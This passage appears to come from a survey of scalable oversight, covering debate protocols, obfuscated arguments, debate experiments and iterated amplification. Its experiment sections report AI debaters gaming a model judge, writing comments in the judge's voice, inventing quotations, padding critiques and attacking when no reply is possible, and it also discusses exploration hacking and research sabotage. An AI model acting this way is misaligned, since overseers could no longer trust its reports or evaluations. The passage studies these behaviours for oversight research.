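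These figures are not quite comparable, because the judge chose from ten digits when working alone and from two in a debate. To make up for this, the researchers played a separate game for each of the nine wrong digits and counted the image as a loss for the honest debater if it lost any of them. In a version that was harder for the honest debater, the liar did not have to name a digit in advance and won if the judge picked any wrong one. The honest debater then won only 74.4% of the time with six pixels and 59.7% with four, so much of the benefit came from making the liar commit to one digit.

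Neither debater could misreport a pixel, and both used a search program with full access to the judge instead of learning to debate. The experiment therefore tests whether opposing debaters select better evidence than random selection would provide, not whether a judge can follow an argument in words.

### Obfuscated arguments

Bob wins the prime-counting debate because he always knows which half contains the lie. A real debater may know that a conclusion is false without being able to find the mistake in the argument for it. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that dishonest debaters could exploit this when people debated physics problems. They called arguments with such hard-to-find mistakes obfuscated arguments.

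Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that it is not prime, but nobody has published its factors. Suppose Alice says it is prime. She splits the range of possible smaller factors in half and claims that neither half contains one. Bob knows that one of these claims is false, but if he could always tell which, he could factor the number. If he guesses at each halving, the chance that the factor is still in his chosen range after ten halvings is 1 in 1,024, and he would need about a thousand halvings to find it.

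Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would defeat debate, because Bob could explain to the judge that factoring is hard and that a failure to find factors therefore means little. Their general method is more worrying. To defend a false claim F, Alice picks a statement A that is about as likely to be true as false. She then claims that A is true and that A implies F. If A is true, the second claim is wrong, because F is false. If A is false, only the first claim is wrong, because in formal logic a false statement implies anything. Exactly one claim is therefore wrong, but someone who doesn't know whether A is true can't tell which. Alice can defend each claim in the same way, so after ten rounds she has 1,024 claims, only one of which is false.

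Bob, the honest debater, can only say that there must be a mistake somewhere. But a dishonest debater could say the same about a long and correct argument. A judge will therefore reject good arguments if they accept this objection and accept bad ones if they dismiss it. Barnes and Christiano could construct obfuscated arguments that resembled honest ones for every physics question they studied.

This greatly reduces the range of problems debate can reliably solve. Barnes and Christiano had extended debate with unlimited debaters from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that contains PSPACE, by letting each debater question separate copies of the other. They concluded that with realistic debaters, a judge can trust only answers to problems in MA, which is roughly NP with a judge who can also toss coins. In other words, the argument has to be short enough for a debater to check all of it. An expert may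 be rightly confident of an answer because of long experience, but have no argument of that length that a layperson could follow.

### Writing out the whole argument

One reply is to stop Alice from leaving anything out. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, model human judgment as a black box that answers one yes-or-no question at a time. The simplest version of their protocol has three steps:

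1. Alice writes out all her reasoning. Where it depends on human judgment, she predicts what a person would say.
2. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge checks that step, consulting a person at most once.

Under the theorem, if the reasoning takes T steps, an honest debater needs at most on the order of T log T steps, and the number of human judgments stays constant regardless of T. The honest side wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, which is a precise version of the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Alice could not use her trick with RSA-2048, because she would have to write out a test of every possible factor.

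People do not always agree, so a second version uses probabilities. Suppose Alice is reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and she leaves out a study because she thinks 75% of people would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob objects, the judge asks a group of people, and Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 75%. She wins the debate at least 60% of the time if her overall answer is right and at most 40% if it is wrong. The majority result of 101 independent debates would be correct about 98% of the time.

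The second theorem applies only if small errors don't change the conclusion too much. If the probabilities of human answers change by some amount, the probability of the final answer must change by at most K times that amount. The number of human judgments needed grows with K². Both versions also assume that the models can predict human judgments accurately and that those judgments are right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when people are consistently wrong about some questions.

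The biggest drawback is the length of the transcript. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explained in 2024 that a model may have learned shortcuts that nobody can check directly. If it solves a problem in 1,000 steps, and each step would take another 1,000 to justify to a person, a full transcript would have a million steps. Alice could instead write out her 1,000 steps and expand only the one that Bob disputes, for a total of 2,000. But then she can include steps that neither debater is able to check and make one of them false, which is the same obfuscation problem as before.

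The 2024 article considers a way for Bob to catch Alice claiming to know something she cannot work out. He could multiply two primes himself and ask a fresh copy of Alice about the result. This works only if Bob can create a problem of the right kind along with its answer, and for some problems doing so is as hard as solving them.

### Estimating instead of finding the flaw

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, go back to splitting arguments into parts, but Bob no longer has to find the mistake:

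1. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, says how likely the subclaims are to be true.
3. Alice picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. They repeat the process with that subclaim until they reach one that a person can judge.

In each round, Bob's error is the difference between his probability for the current claim and the probability implied by his estimates for its subclaims. In the last round, the person's verdict replaces the implied probability. Alice gains points in proportion to Bob's error if she correctly identifies whether his probability is too high or too low, and loses points if she gets this wrong. Later rounds are worth more. She also earns a small reward at the start if her answer agrees with Bob's first estimate.

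Suppose Alice makes an obfuscated argument with ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. Alice picks one at random and says that 90% is too low. Nine times out of ten the subclaim is true and she gains 0.1; otherwise she loses 0.9. On average she gains nothing, and she would do no better by saying that 90% was too high.

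The theorem shows that for any strategy Alice uses, some Bob with only somewhat more computing power can limit her reward to little more than what she earns by answering correctly. It also shows that an honest Alice can secure a minimum reward against any Bob, provided she knows the answer to every subclaim that might come up and her argument is stable.

Stability means that small errors about the subclaims cannot have a large effect on the conclusion. To see why this matters, suppose the conclusion needs all ten subclaims to be true, they are all true, and Bob dishonestly says the conclusion is certainly false. He can still give each subclaim a 90% probability by pretending that exactly one is false. Alice then gains only 0.1 for exposing him, even though he is completely wrong about the conclusion.

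The paper uses a number ρ to measure how sensitive a conclusion is to errors in its subclaims. If each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion may be wrong with probability at most ρε. An argument that needs all ten of its subclaims has ρ = 10. Suppose instead that the conclusion is that most studies support a drug, and two thirds of them do. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn it, so ρ = 4. A low ρ also makes training more practical. With ten subclaims in each of three rounds, an opponent who picks subclaims at random finds a single flaw once in 1,000 debates. With ρ = 4, a useful signal takes on the order of 4³ = 64 debates.

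The protocol rejects unstable arguments from the prover, even correct ones. This is safe but makes debate less useful, because it rules out many mathematical proofs, where one wrong step ruins the result. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving those to proof assistants. The first version of their theorem defined stability incorrectly, and a revision in July 2026 fixed the error.

For trained models, the guarantee is that Alice answers correctly with probability above 1 − 5ε if she settles on her best strategy knowing that Bob will respond as well as he can. To get 95% accuracy with ρ = 4 and three rounds of splitting, her arguments would have to meet each of the two conditions on all but about 0.004% of questions. The proof shows only that a suitable Bob exists. It constructs him by repeatedly correcting his estimates wherever Alice could distinguish them from the truth, a procedure nobody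 could run because it requires the true answers. The bound on Bob's computing contains the factor 2³𐞥, where q is the number of subclaims per round. This factor is 64 for two subclaims but about a billion for ten, so Alice can present only a few at a time.

In the discussion below Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Barnes admired the technical work but wrote that the protocol does not solve the examples that had first raised the problem. One can always avoid being fooled by ignoring every suspicious argument, but the difficulty is accepting the honest ones that look the same. Irving agreed that experiments were needed to see how often obfuscation arises and how often stable arguments exist. He added that Bob has to know what Alice knows, because if she is a much stronger model, she can use arguments he cannot defend against.

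### When true statements mislead

Arguments in which every step is necessary also cause trouble in a much simpler model of debate. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) describes the world as a list of facts, which debaters take turns revealing. They make only true statements, because an opponent could expose a lie and the judge could check it. The judge updates correctly on each fact but ignores why the debater chose it.

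The judge reaches the right answer if each debater has enough turns to reveal every relevant fact. With even one turn too few, the result can be as wrong as possible. If an answer is "yes" only when 20 separate facts are all true, an honest debater needs 20 turns to prove it, while the opponent just has to avoid mentioning them. On other questions, the judge stays in doubt until the last fact is revealed, because that fact can reverse the answer. A dishonest debater can also raise an unlikely problem that the honest one has to spend a turn explaining away.

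Debate does better when each fact is independent evidence, because the order of the arguments then makes no difference. Even so, a short debate can favour the wrong side. Suppose the judge starts at even odds. Six weak pieces of evidence each double the odds that a claim is true, and two strong pieces each divide them by four. All eight together give odds of 64/16, or four to one in favour. If the debate ends after each side has presented two pieces, the odds are 4/16, or four to one against.

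Kovařík and Carey suggest that designers watch for outcomes that change a lot when the debaters swap places, because such a debate is probably not tracking the truth.

### What else would have to hold

A sound game is only one part of an argument that a trained system is safe. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline the rest as a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. They consider an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by inventing results. A developer who had trained this agent through debate would need to defend four claims:

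1. Training has brought the debaters close to their best possible play.
2. Debaters who play this well make mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training during deployment keeps that fraction small.
4. That many mistakes cannot cause unacceptable harm.

The second claim holds only if the protocol withstands obfuscation and human judges usually reward correct answers. If people share a bias, debate can reproduce it efficiently. Irving gives the example of safety research, where people like to be optimistic that a new scheme will work. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) argues that even honest debaters who keep to their task can disclose undesirable information in the transcript.

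For the fourth claim, Buhl and colleagues restrict how the company uses the system. One copy answers researchers' questions but cannot run code. Another works in a data centre with no outside connection for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back a report. The company then resets the data centre. If 1% of 1,000 reports were false, the company could probably survive the ten bad ones, but the same error rate would be unacceptable if a single action could cause a disaster. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects that safety cases for AI alignment tend to justify a system after its development. In established safety-critical industries, engineers use them to reduce hazards throughout a system's life.

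The first claim may be the hardest to support. A model could preserve a dishonest habit by never trying the counterarguments that would expose it, so training would never reward them. Researchers call this exploration hacking. Developers might look for it by training Bob further while keeping Alice fixed. A large drop in Alice's score would mean that Bob had been missing good replies, but finding no drop would not prove that none existed. Buhl and colleagues have several such ideas but no reliable method, and they do not think anyone can yet make a strong safety case from debate.

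## How debate performs in experiments

Most researchers studying debate have used existing debaters to test whether judges reach the right verdict more often after a debate. A few have trained models to win debates and tested whether the models' answers improve. Irving and colleagues proposed this training in 2018, but it takes far more computation.

Both kinds of test usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one expert, human or model, argues for an answer unopposed. Many studies randomly assign the consultant to argue for the right answer or a wrong one, so a judge who always sides with the consultant will be correct half the time.

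### When only the debaters have the evidence

The early experiments used reading comprehension. Judges chose between two answers to a question about a long story, which the debaters knew but the judges had not read in full. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues gave judges one written argument for each answer. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), they added a round of counter-arguments. In both studies, judges did no better with the arguments than without them.

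In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had more success with human debaters, who supported their arguments with quotations from the story. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy, where dishonest consultants fooled them 40% of the time. Debate had no advantage when models replaced the human experts, as judges were right 78% of the time after a debate and 80% after a consultancy. The models quoted less than half as much of the story as people did, and 35% of what they quoted in debates was repetition.

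Debate worked better with stronger models. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, found that debates between models helped both human judges and weaker model judges, who became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive. Debate looked good partly because consultancy did so badly. According to Julian Michael's talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the model judge in that study believed consultants about 90% of the time. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, then trained debaters on the same kind of question and raised the judge's accuracy by about four percentage points. An earlier attempt at training had produced no significant gain.

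In all these experiments, a debater could help the judge just by quoting the right sentence. This is useful when a supervisor has no time to read a long document, but supervising a model that reasons better than the supervisor is a different problem.

### When the judge can see the whole problem

Debate's advantage shrinks when judges have the same information as the debaters. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that a 2024 study led by Zachary Kenton of Google DeepMind found weak or no gains under these conditions. They then looked for what distinguishes the cases where debate helps.

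In one version of debate, a proposer solves a problem and a critic says whether it agrees with the solution. The two exchange arguments, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is right. The critic is free to agree, so neither debater has to argue against its own assessment. The problems came from programming contests and from ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that require inferring a rule from example grids.

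Elasky and colleagues measured the judge's performance with macro-F1. For one kind of verdict, such as "correct", the F1 score is

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP counts the times the judge gives that verdict rightly, FP the times it gives it wrongly and FN the times it should have given it but didn't. Macro-F1 is the average of the scores for "correct" and "incorrect". Suppose a proposer is right 60.8% of the time and the judge always agrees. The judge's accuracy is 60.8%, which sounds respectable, but its F1 is 0.756 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", so its macro-F1 is only 0.378.

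The table shows the five pairings. The last column gives the share of correct verdicts in which the judge worked through the problem on its own instead of summarising what others had said.

| Task | Debater and judge | Problems each solves alone | Gain over consultancy, in points of macro-F1 | Judge checks for itself: consultancy, then debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 74% and 65% | 14.0, or 7.3 with a simpler prompt | 99%, 98% |
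| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | 63% and 13% | 14.0 | 88%, 91% |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | 61% and 29% | 15.7 | 100%, 100% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 68% and 59% | 1.4 (not significant) | 82%, 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 65% and 52% | −0.2 (not significant) | 67%, 53% |

Debate helped when the critic was better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than a judge who saw only the solution, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two pairings where debate failed, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less when it had a critic. Since neither condition held in either pairing, the experiment cannot show which matters more. Elasky and colleagues call the pattern a hypothesis because it rests on five pairings.

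Most of the improvement came from judges rejecting more wrong solutions. In the three successful pairings, judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong solutions and rejected about as many correct ones as before. This is the more valuable kind of improvement for training, because accepting a wrong answer rewards the model for bad reasoning. Nearly all of the improvement came from the critic's first statement. Verdicts with and without the later rebuttals agreed in 94 to 99% of cases, so one independent critique may be enough when the aim is only to label an answer.

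The judges may have mostly adopted the critic's verdict, since their scores ended up within three points of its own. In a later update, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky and colleagues looked separately at cases where the critic was wrong. The stronger Qwen judge's recall, the share of cases it labelled correctly, dropped from 0.875 to 0.466 on these cases. They were probably harder, but the researchers conclude that the judge was likely "just rubber stamping", which a judge can do even when it writes out its own derivation.

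A commenter on the update objected that macro-F1 favours judges who split their verdicts evenly, which could make debate look better than it is. Elasky and colleagues replied that the gains in plain accuracy were smaller but still significant, at 7.6 to 10.9 points in the three successful pairings. The commenter also thought that a critic who is free to agree is more like the judge's assistant than an opponent.

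The update added mathematics problems, where debate's apparent benefit depends on what it is compared with. With the gpt-oss models, debate scored 0.746 and consultancy 0.682, but a judge who saw the solution without any further argument scored 0.750. The consultant's arguments had therefore lowered the judge's score, while debate left it almost unchanged.

### Training a model through debate

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence so far on training with debate. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model replaces the human who rates answers. The team trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics, using the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge could solve about two thirds of the problems itself. The model in training started slightly below that and soon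 passed it.

Each round of training had four steps:

1. Alice, the generator, writes a solution.
2. Bob, the critic, reads it and writes a critique.
3. The judge reads both and decides eight times, independently, whether Alice's final answer is right.
4. Alice's reward r is the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's is 1 − r.

If Alice wins six of the eight votes, she receives 0.75 and Bob receives 0.25. The same model plays both roles and learns from both, while the judge's weights stay frozen. Alice and Bob can each reason in private before they write. The judge never sees the true answer.

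For comparison, the team trained one model with the judge but no critic. They trained another with the true answers as its reward, to estimate how well training could go if the judge made no mistakes. On problems not used in training, accuracy peaked at 72.6% with the judge alone, 74.7% with debate and 77.3% with true answers. Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and true answers, or (74.7 − 72.6)/(77.3 − 72.6).

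The two-point gain is modest. The more important result is that with a critic, accuracy stayed close to its peak as training continued, whereas without one it fell even as the model's reward kept rising. Developers who have an answer key can stop training at the peak, but then they don't need a judge. Without an answer key, they can't tell when accuracy peaks, so they need a method that still works if they train for too long.

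The team tracked the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth:

MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TN is the number of wrong answers that the judge rejects. Suppose Alice writes 100 solutions, of which 70 are right, and the judge accepts 65 of the right ones and 10 of the wrong ones. The MCC is 0.63. Alice then learns a trick that gets 69 of the right ones and 25 of the wrong ones accepted. Her average reward rises from 0.75 to 0.94, but the MCC drops to 0.29. The team saw this pattern without a critic, whereas the MCC stayed stable for much longer with one.

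The model trained without a critic learned obvious tricks, inserting comments in the voice of the judge or Bob. By 30% of the way through training, it did this in about 90% of its solutions. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. In the debate runs, Alice took some shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed, but did not develop the same tricks.

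Kenton and colleagues also tested whether instructions could undermine the training by telling Alice to give wrong answers. Early in training she did, sometimes writing that she was supposed to. She soon learned to ignore the instruction, because correct solutions won more votes. The team considers this a mild test. A model that had acquired a harmful goal through its own training might be much harder to correct than one following a prompt.

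The evidence has some statistical weaknesses. It comes from only eight training runs, three without a critic, four with one and one with true answers. The team calculated a 99.9% probability that debate reached the higher peak, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. The difference after the peak is much larger and does not depend on this calculation.

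### When critics fool the judge

Debate protected the judge from Alice but did not automatically stop Bob from misleading it. In early runs with no limit on critique length, Bob wrote more and more, exploited the judge's preference for long answers and won on almost every problem. In a post about the same work, Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that accuracy then collapsed. All the successful runs penalised Bob for exceeding a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words. The team thinks critics will fool the judge unless developers restrict them in some way.

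Even with the limit, Bob was a flawed critic. The standard prompt told him to be an "Honest Broker" and to confirm correct solutions. Early in training he often did, but later he rarely conceded anything, because he received a higher reward when Alice lost. He pointed out steps that Alice had skipped, but also quibbled over the wording of problems. When the team weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and keeping its answers under 50 words, Bob began inventing quotations from Alice's solution and falsely claiming that she had misread the problem, and the judge often believed him.

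With the weakened judge, accuracy held up best when Alice could reply to Bob's critique, less well with the critique alone and worst with no critic. With the normal judge, the reply made no difference. Elasky and colleagues found no benefit from rebuttals, perhaps because their critics were not trained to win and had little incentive to bluff, leaving less for a rebuttal to expose.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton argue that the behaviour of Bob, the critic, matters little, since developers would keep only Alice's first answer. They compare Bob to a defence lawyer who argues as forcefully as possible whether or not the client is guilty. In their view, a critic may even lie if this makes Alice's solutions better. But they worry that the word limit could prevent Bob from explaining a subtle mistake. A critic can identify an arithmetic slip in 50 words, but may need several pages to explain what is wrong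 with the design of an experiment.

Wells and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 2026 and saw more of the harm. Their critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language. In longer debates, it agreed with the solution at first, then attacked it in its final statement, when the other side could no longer respond. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions, but the generator's accuracy still rose.

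Those two results are compatible. Suppose the critic's attacks leave the judge accepting only 30% of right solutions and 10% of wrong ones. The judge then rejects most right solutions, but a right solution still earns three times as much reward on average as a wrong one, so training still favours it. This difference could disappear as the critic improves. Kenton and colleagues point out that the model used by Wells and colleagues could already solve most of its problems at the start, and that the researchers had restricted its private reasoning to make the task harder. This left less for either player to learn about mathematics, and may have made persuasion the easier way to win.

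There is some disagreement over whether the critic needs training at all. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, imitated training by generating many candidate solutions and critiques and selecting those the judge scored highest. On programming problems, selecting solutions this way made them less accurate. Adding a critic reversed this effect, but selecting the highest-scoring critiques brought almost no further benefit. Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, found that a critic that did not train alongside Alice was no better than no critic.

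The difference may come from the method. When researchers select from a fixed pool of solutions, Alice cannot develop new tricks, so a fixed critic is enough. If she is trained over thousands of steps, she could learn what that critic tends to miss. Arcadia Alignment's main comparison also covered only 28 questions, and the group does not regard it as conclusive.

Simpler defences did worse than debate. Kenton and colleagues tried having the judge choose between two solutions, but the model learned to exploit this setup faster than before. Asking Alice to write in short numbered steps lowered her accuracy, and the judge's reliability eventually fell more. They also trained Bob with the true answers to see if he could learn to persuade the judge of the truth, whichever side it was on. He learned to recognise correct solutions reasonably well but was slow to learn to convince the judge, who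 may have been too stubborn or too inconsistent for him to learn from.

### People as judges

Two studies from October 2026 tested people instead of models. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 pairs of statements about little-known scientific and technological developments. One pair concerned whether the American government in the 1970s limited an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only funded exploratory research. Participants chose a statement, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and then chose again. The researchers arranged for about half of the participants to start with a false belief about the general topic.

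Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while accuracy in the consultancy group did not change significantly (51.3% to 48.8%). The debate group had more room to improve because it started lower. Guessing between the two options would give 50% accuracy, so debate brought people from below chance to somewhat above it, which is still poor accuracy for a supervisor.

When small groups voted after the debate, with each vote weighted by the voter's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate with each other didn't improve accuracy further. Among all participants who had read a debate, 61.3% of verdicts were right, compared with 74.0% among those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. Developers could therefore train only on verdicts people feel sure about, but they would have to discard most of the verdicts they collect.

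Model judges gained much less from the same debates. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though this drop was not quite significant. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The researchers also told models to hold a true or false belief about the topic before the debate. Some then improved, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro (from 50.3% to 60.1%), but most did not.

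Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it provides information the judge lacks. The larger models had probably learned the relevant facts already, so they had little to learn from a debate. The models with false beliefs were instructed both to respond from a given perspective and to change their minds for a good reason. Their results may reflect how models handle conflicting instructions more than how well debate works.

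Debate can also help people judge claims on subjects where they have strong opinions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked people with mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 to judge factual claims about it. Both groups were more accurate after debate than after consultancy. Consultancy also made people with mainstream views more confident when they were still wrong, and debate did this much less.

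Consultancy does badly partly because a skilled persuader can argue either side. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that when people were unsure of an answer, language models could talk them into a false one as easily as a true one. Falsehoods were relatively less persuasive only when people were already confident of the truth. People usually consult an AI about things they don't know, which is when a single persuasive adviser is least trustworthy.

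Manipulative arguments can still sway judges when an opponent is there to respond. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each read one debate about a detective story, in which one model accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, one side used a manipulative style: it repeated an early impression, wrote at greater length, used faulty logic or put its argument in technical language. The manipulative side accused the culprit in some debates and the innocent suspect in others. On average, the manipulation moved people's verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2).

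The researchers tried each manipulation on six model judges and kept it only if at least one judge moved towards the manipulative side and none moved away. The 8.6 points therefore measure how much people are swayed by manipulations that already work on a model, and arbitrary rhetoric would probably have less effect. This is still a realistic concern, since training against a model judge would select manipulations in much the same way. None of the four styles had a significant effect alone, so the study doesn't show which is most dangerous.

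The design also removed one of debate's main defences. To keep the comparison clean, Liu and colleagues rewrote only the manipulative side's speeches, so the opponent could not point out the faulty logic or tell the judge to ignore the jargon. Only 30% of people identified the manipulative side unaided. They chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else, so such rebuttals might have helped.

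Speaking order seemed to matter even more. People were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But the order was the same in every debate about a given mystery, and there were only four mysteries, so the difference could come partly from two of them being easier. Overall, people did little better than guessing.

### Why the results differ

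Debate seems to work only when a debater can give the judge something the judge lacks. In the reading experiments this was a passage from the story, and for Carro's human participants it was facts about an unfamiliar technology. In Elasky's experiments everyone saw the same problem, but the critic was better at finding mistakes. When the judge already had the knowledge or skill, as Carro's stronger models and Elasky's gpt-oss judge did, debate could add little.

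The judge must also be able to use what the debater provides, which depends on the task. If a critic says that a program fails on a certain input, the judge can work through that input. A clue in a detective story can be read in several ways, so the judge has less to check and style has more influence. But among Liu's participants who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. The first group may simply have been more careful readers, but it would be easy to test whether telling judges to look for physical evidence helps.

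The studies don't support a general rule that people judge better than models. The human judges in Carro's study gained more from debate than the models did, but many of the models were more accurate both before and after it. The 2024 study led by Kenton found that debate could lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model. Carro's small models fit that pattern, but the human judges don't if, as Carro and her colleagues presume, they were further from the debater's ability than any of the models. People may be worse than a model at recalling facts and better at weighing an argument, so ranking judges on a single scale from weak to strong is probably too simple.

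Experiments with debaters that only follow a prompt provide little evidence of how trained debaters would behave. Elasky's critics could agree with a correct solution, and their mistakes were mostly failures to object. After training with a reward for winning, Kenton's critic objected to almost everything, even though it was prompted to be honest. Liu's manipulative debaters needed instructions to manipulate, but the critics trained by Kenton and by Wells learned similar methods without any. None of these studies tested such critics on people, who would face tactics refined by training and not just those written by a researcher.

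The experiments also provide little evidence about obfuscated arguments. Most of the problems had solutions short enough for a capable critic to read in full, and Elasky and colleagues say that the concern does not directly apply to their set-up. Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed the prover–estimator protocol for this problem, and Guan and Hou made a first attempt to train models with it in *When Debate Fails*. Guan and Hou carefully matched the rewards to the theory but found that the incentives still went wrong.

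## Iterated amplification

In iterated amplification, copies of a model answer the parts of a hard question, and a person combines their answers. Unlike the models in a debate, the copies do not compete to win. Christiano and colleagues call the team of person and copies Amplify(H, X), where H is the person and X is the current model.

Suppose a city wants to know which of two designs for a transit system is better. Finding out from experience could take ten years. H instead asks one copy of X which design would be more useful, another which would cost less, and a third what could go wrong with each. H then weighs the answers, which involves facts as well as value judgments, such as how much risk the city should accept. H can also split these questions further, for instance by dividing costs into construction, maintenance and disruption. If the designs fill hundreds of pages, H can look at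 small parts of them and leave the rest to the copies.

The team doesn't have to be efficient. If ten copies working together do only 10% better than one, the model can still learn from the team's answers.

### How the training works

Four processes run at the same time:

1. H receives a question, asks X a fixed number of subquestions one after another, and gives a final answer. A program records every decision H makes.
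2. A second model, H′, learns from these records to predict which subquestions H would ask and how H would combine the answers.
3. H′ takes H's place and answers many more questions with the help of X.
4. X learns to give the final answers from step 3 directly, without asking any subquestions.

The first and third processes are amplification, and the fourth is distillation. H′ saves the person's time. It has to keep learning because the answers H receives change as X improves.

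At first X answers at random, so the team is no better than H alone. X soon learns to answer the questions that H can answer without help. H can then rely on X for those and answer slightly harder ones, which X learns next. AlphaZero improved in a similar way, by learning to predict the moves that a search through many positions had chosen. But the rules of chess determine who won a game, while in amplification the only standard for a good answer is the way H splits questions and combines answers.

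The trained model does not have to work the way the team did. It may learn shortcuts that treat the problem as a whole, which can save a great deal of computation, but people can then no longer read the intermediate steps.

### The 2018 experiment

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five kinds of puzzle. One involved a permutation, which is like a fixed way of shuffling 64 cards. X had to compute where a card would be after the shuffle was repeated a given number of times.

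To follow a card through 64 shuffles, H asks one copy where the card will be after 32, then asks another copy where a card in that position will be after 32 more. Each run of 32 is split in half in the same way, and six rounds of halving reduce the problem to single shuffles, whose effect H can look up. If the number of shuffles in a run is odd, H adds one at the end. The experiment went up to 63 shuffles.

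H never has to go through all six rounds. Once X can handle 16 shuffles, H needs only two calls to X to handle 32, and X then learns to do 32 in one step.

| Task | How H splits it | Examples of splitting needed |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a card through repeated shuffles | Do half the shuffles, then the other half | 7,000 |
| Find the value of a variable | Find the two variables it depends on, then look up the result | 6,000 |
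| Add up a function over all inputs that match a pattern | Fill the first gap with 0, then with 1, and add the two sums | 10,000 |
| Find the label of the tree that a point belongs to | Find a point on the way to the label, then ask about that point | 20,000 |
| Find the shortest distance between two points in a network | Find the first step, then ask for the distance from there | 24,000 |

X learned all five tasks almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers. That model needed tens of millions of labelled answers, whereas amplification needed only the thousands of examples in the table. Amplification used about twice as much computation per question, because the team has to produce each answer before X can learn from it.

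A hand-written program stood in for H throughout. The experiment therefore shows that the training is stable when somebody already knows how to split the problem, but it does not test whether people can split problems that matter to them. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They could also choose training questions that included every subquestion H would ask, whereas developers working on a realistic task would have to work out what those questions are.

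### Humans consulting HCH

In *Humans Consulting HCH*, Christiano (2018) describes where this process leads by imagining a man called Hugh, whose machine answers questions exactly as Hugh would if he could use the machine. Hugh is therefore consulting a copy of himself, who can consult further copies, and so on. This endless tree of people is called HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH". Hubinger points out that a model trained to imitate the amplified team would match HCH only if it predicted perfectly, which would take unlimited data, computation and model size.

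Christiano considers HCH the best precise definition he knows of a person's "enlightened judgment", though he says it has plenty of problems. One is that the definition doesn't always determine an answer. If Hugh passes every question on unchanged, nobody does any work. If the questions run in a circle, several answers may be consistent with the definition. One commenter imagined an answer that brainwashes whoever reads it into giving the same answer. Christiano agreed that developers would have to rule out bad solutions like this and could not assume the method would avoid them.

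Hugh can avoid circular chains of questions by asking only questions simpler than the one he was given. If he is asked to prove a mathematical conjecture, he might identify three smaller results that would let him prove it, and ask a separate copy of himself to prove each one. Those copies can ask for even smaller results, until the proofs are easy.

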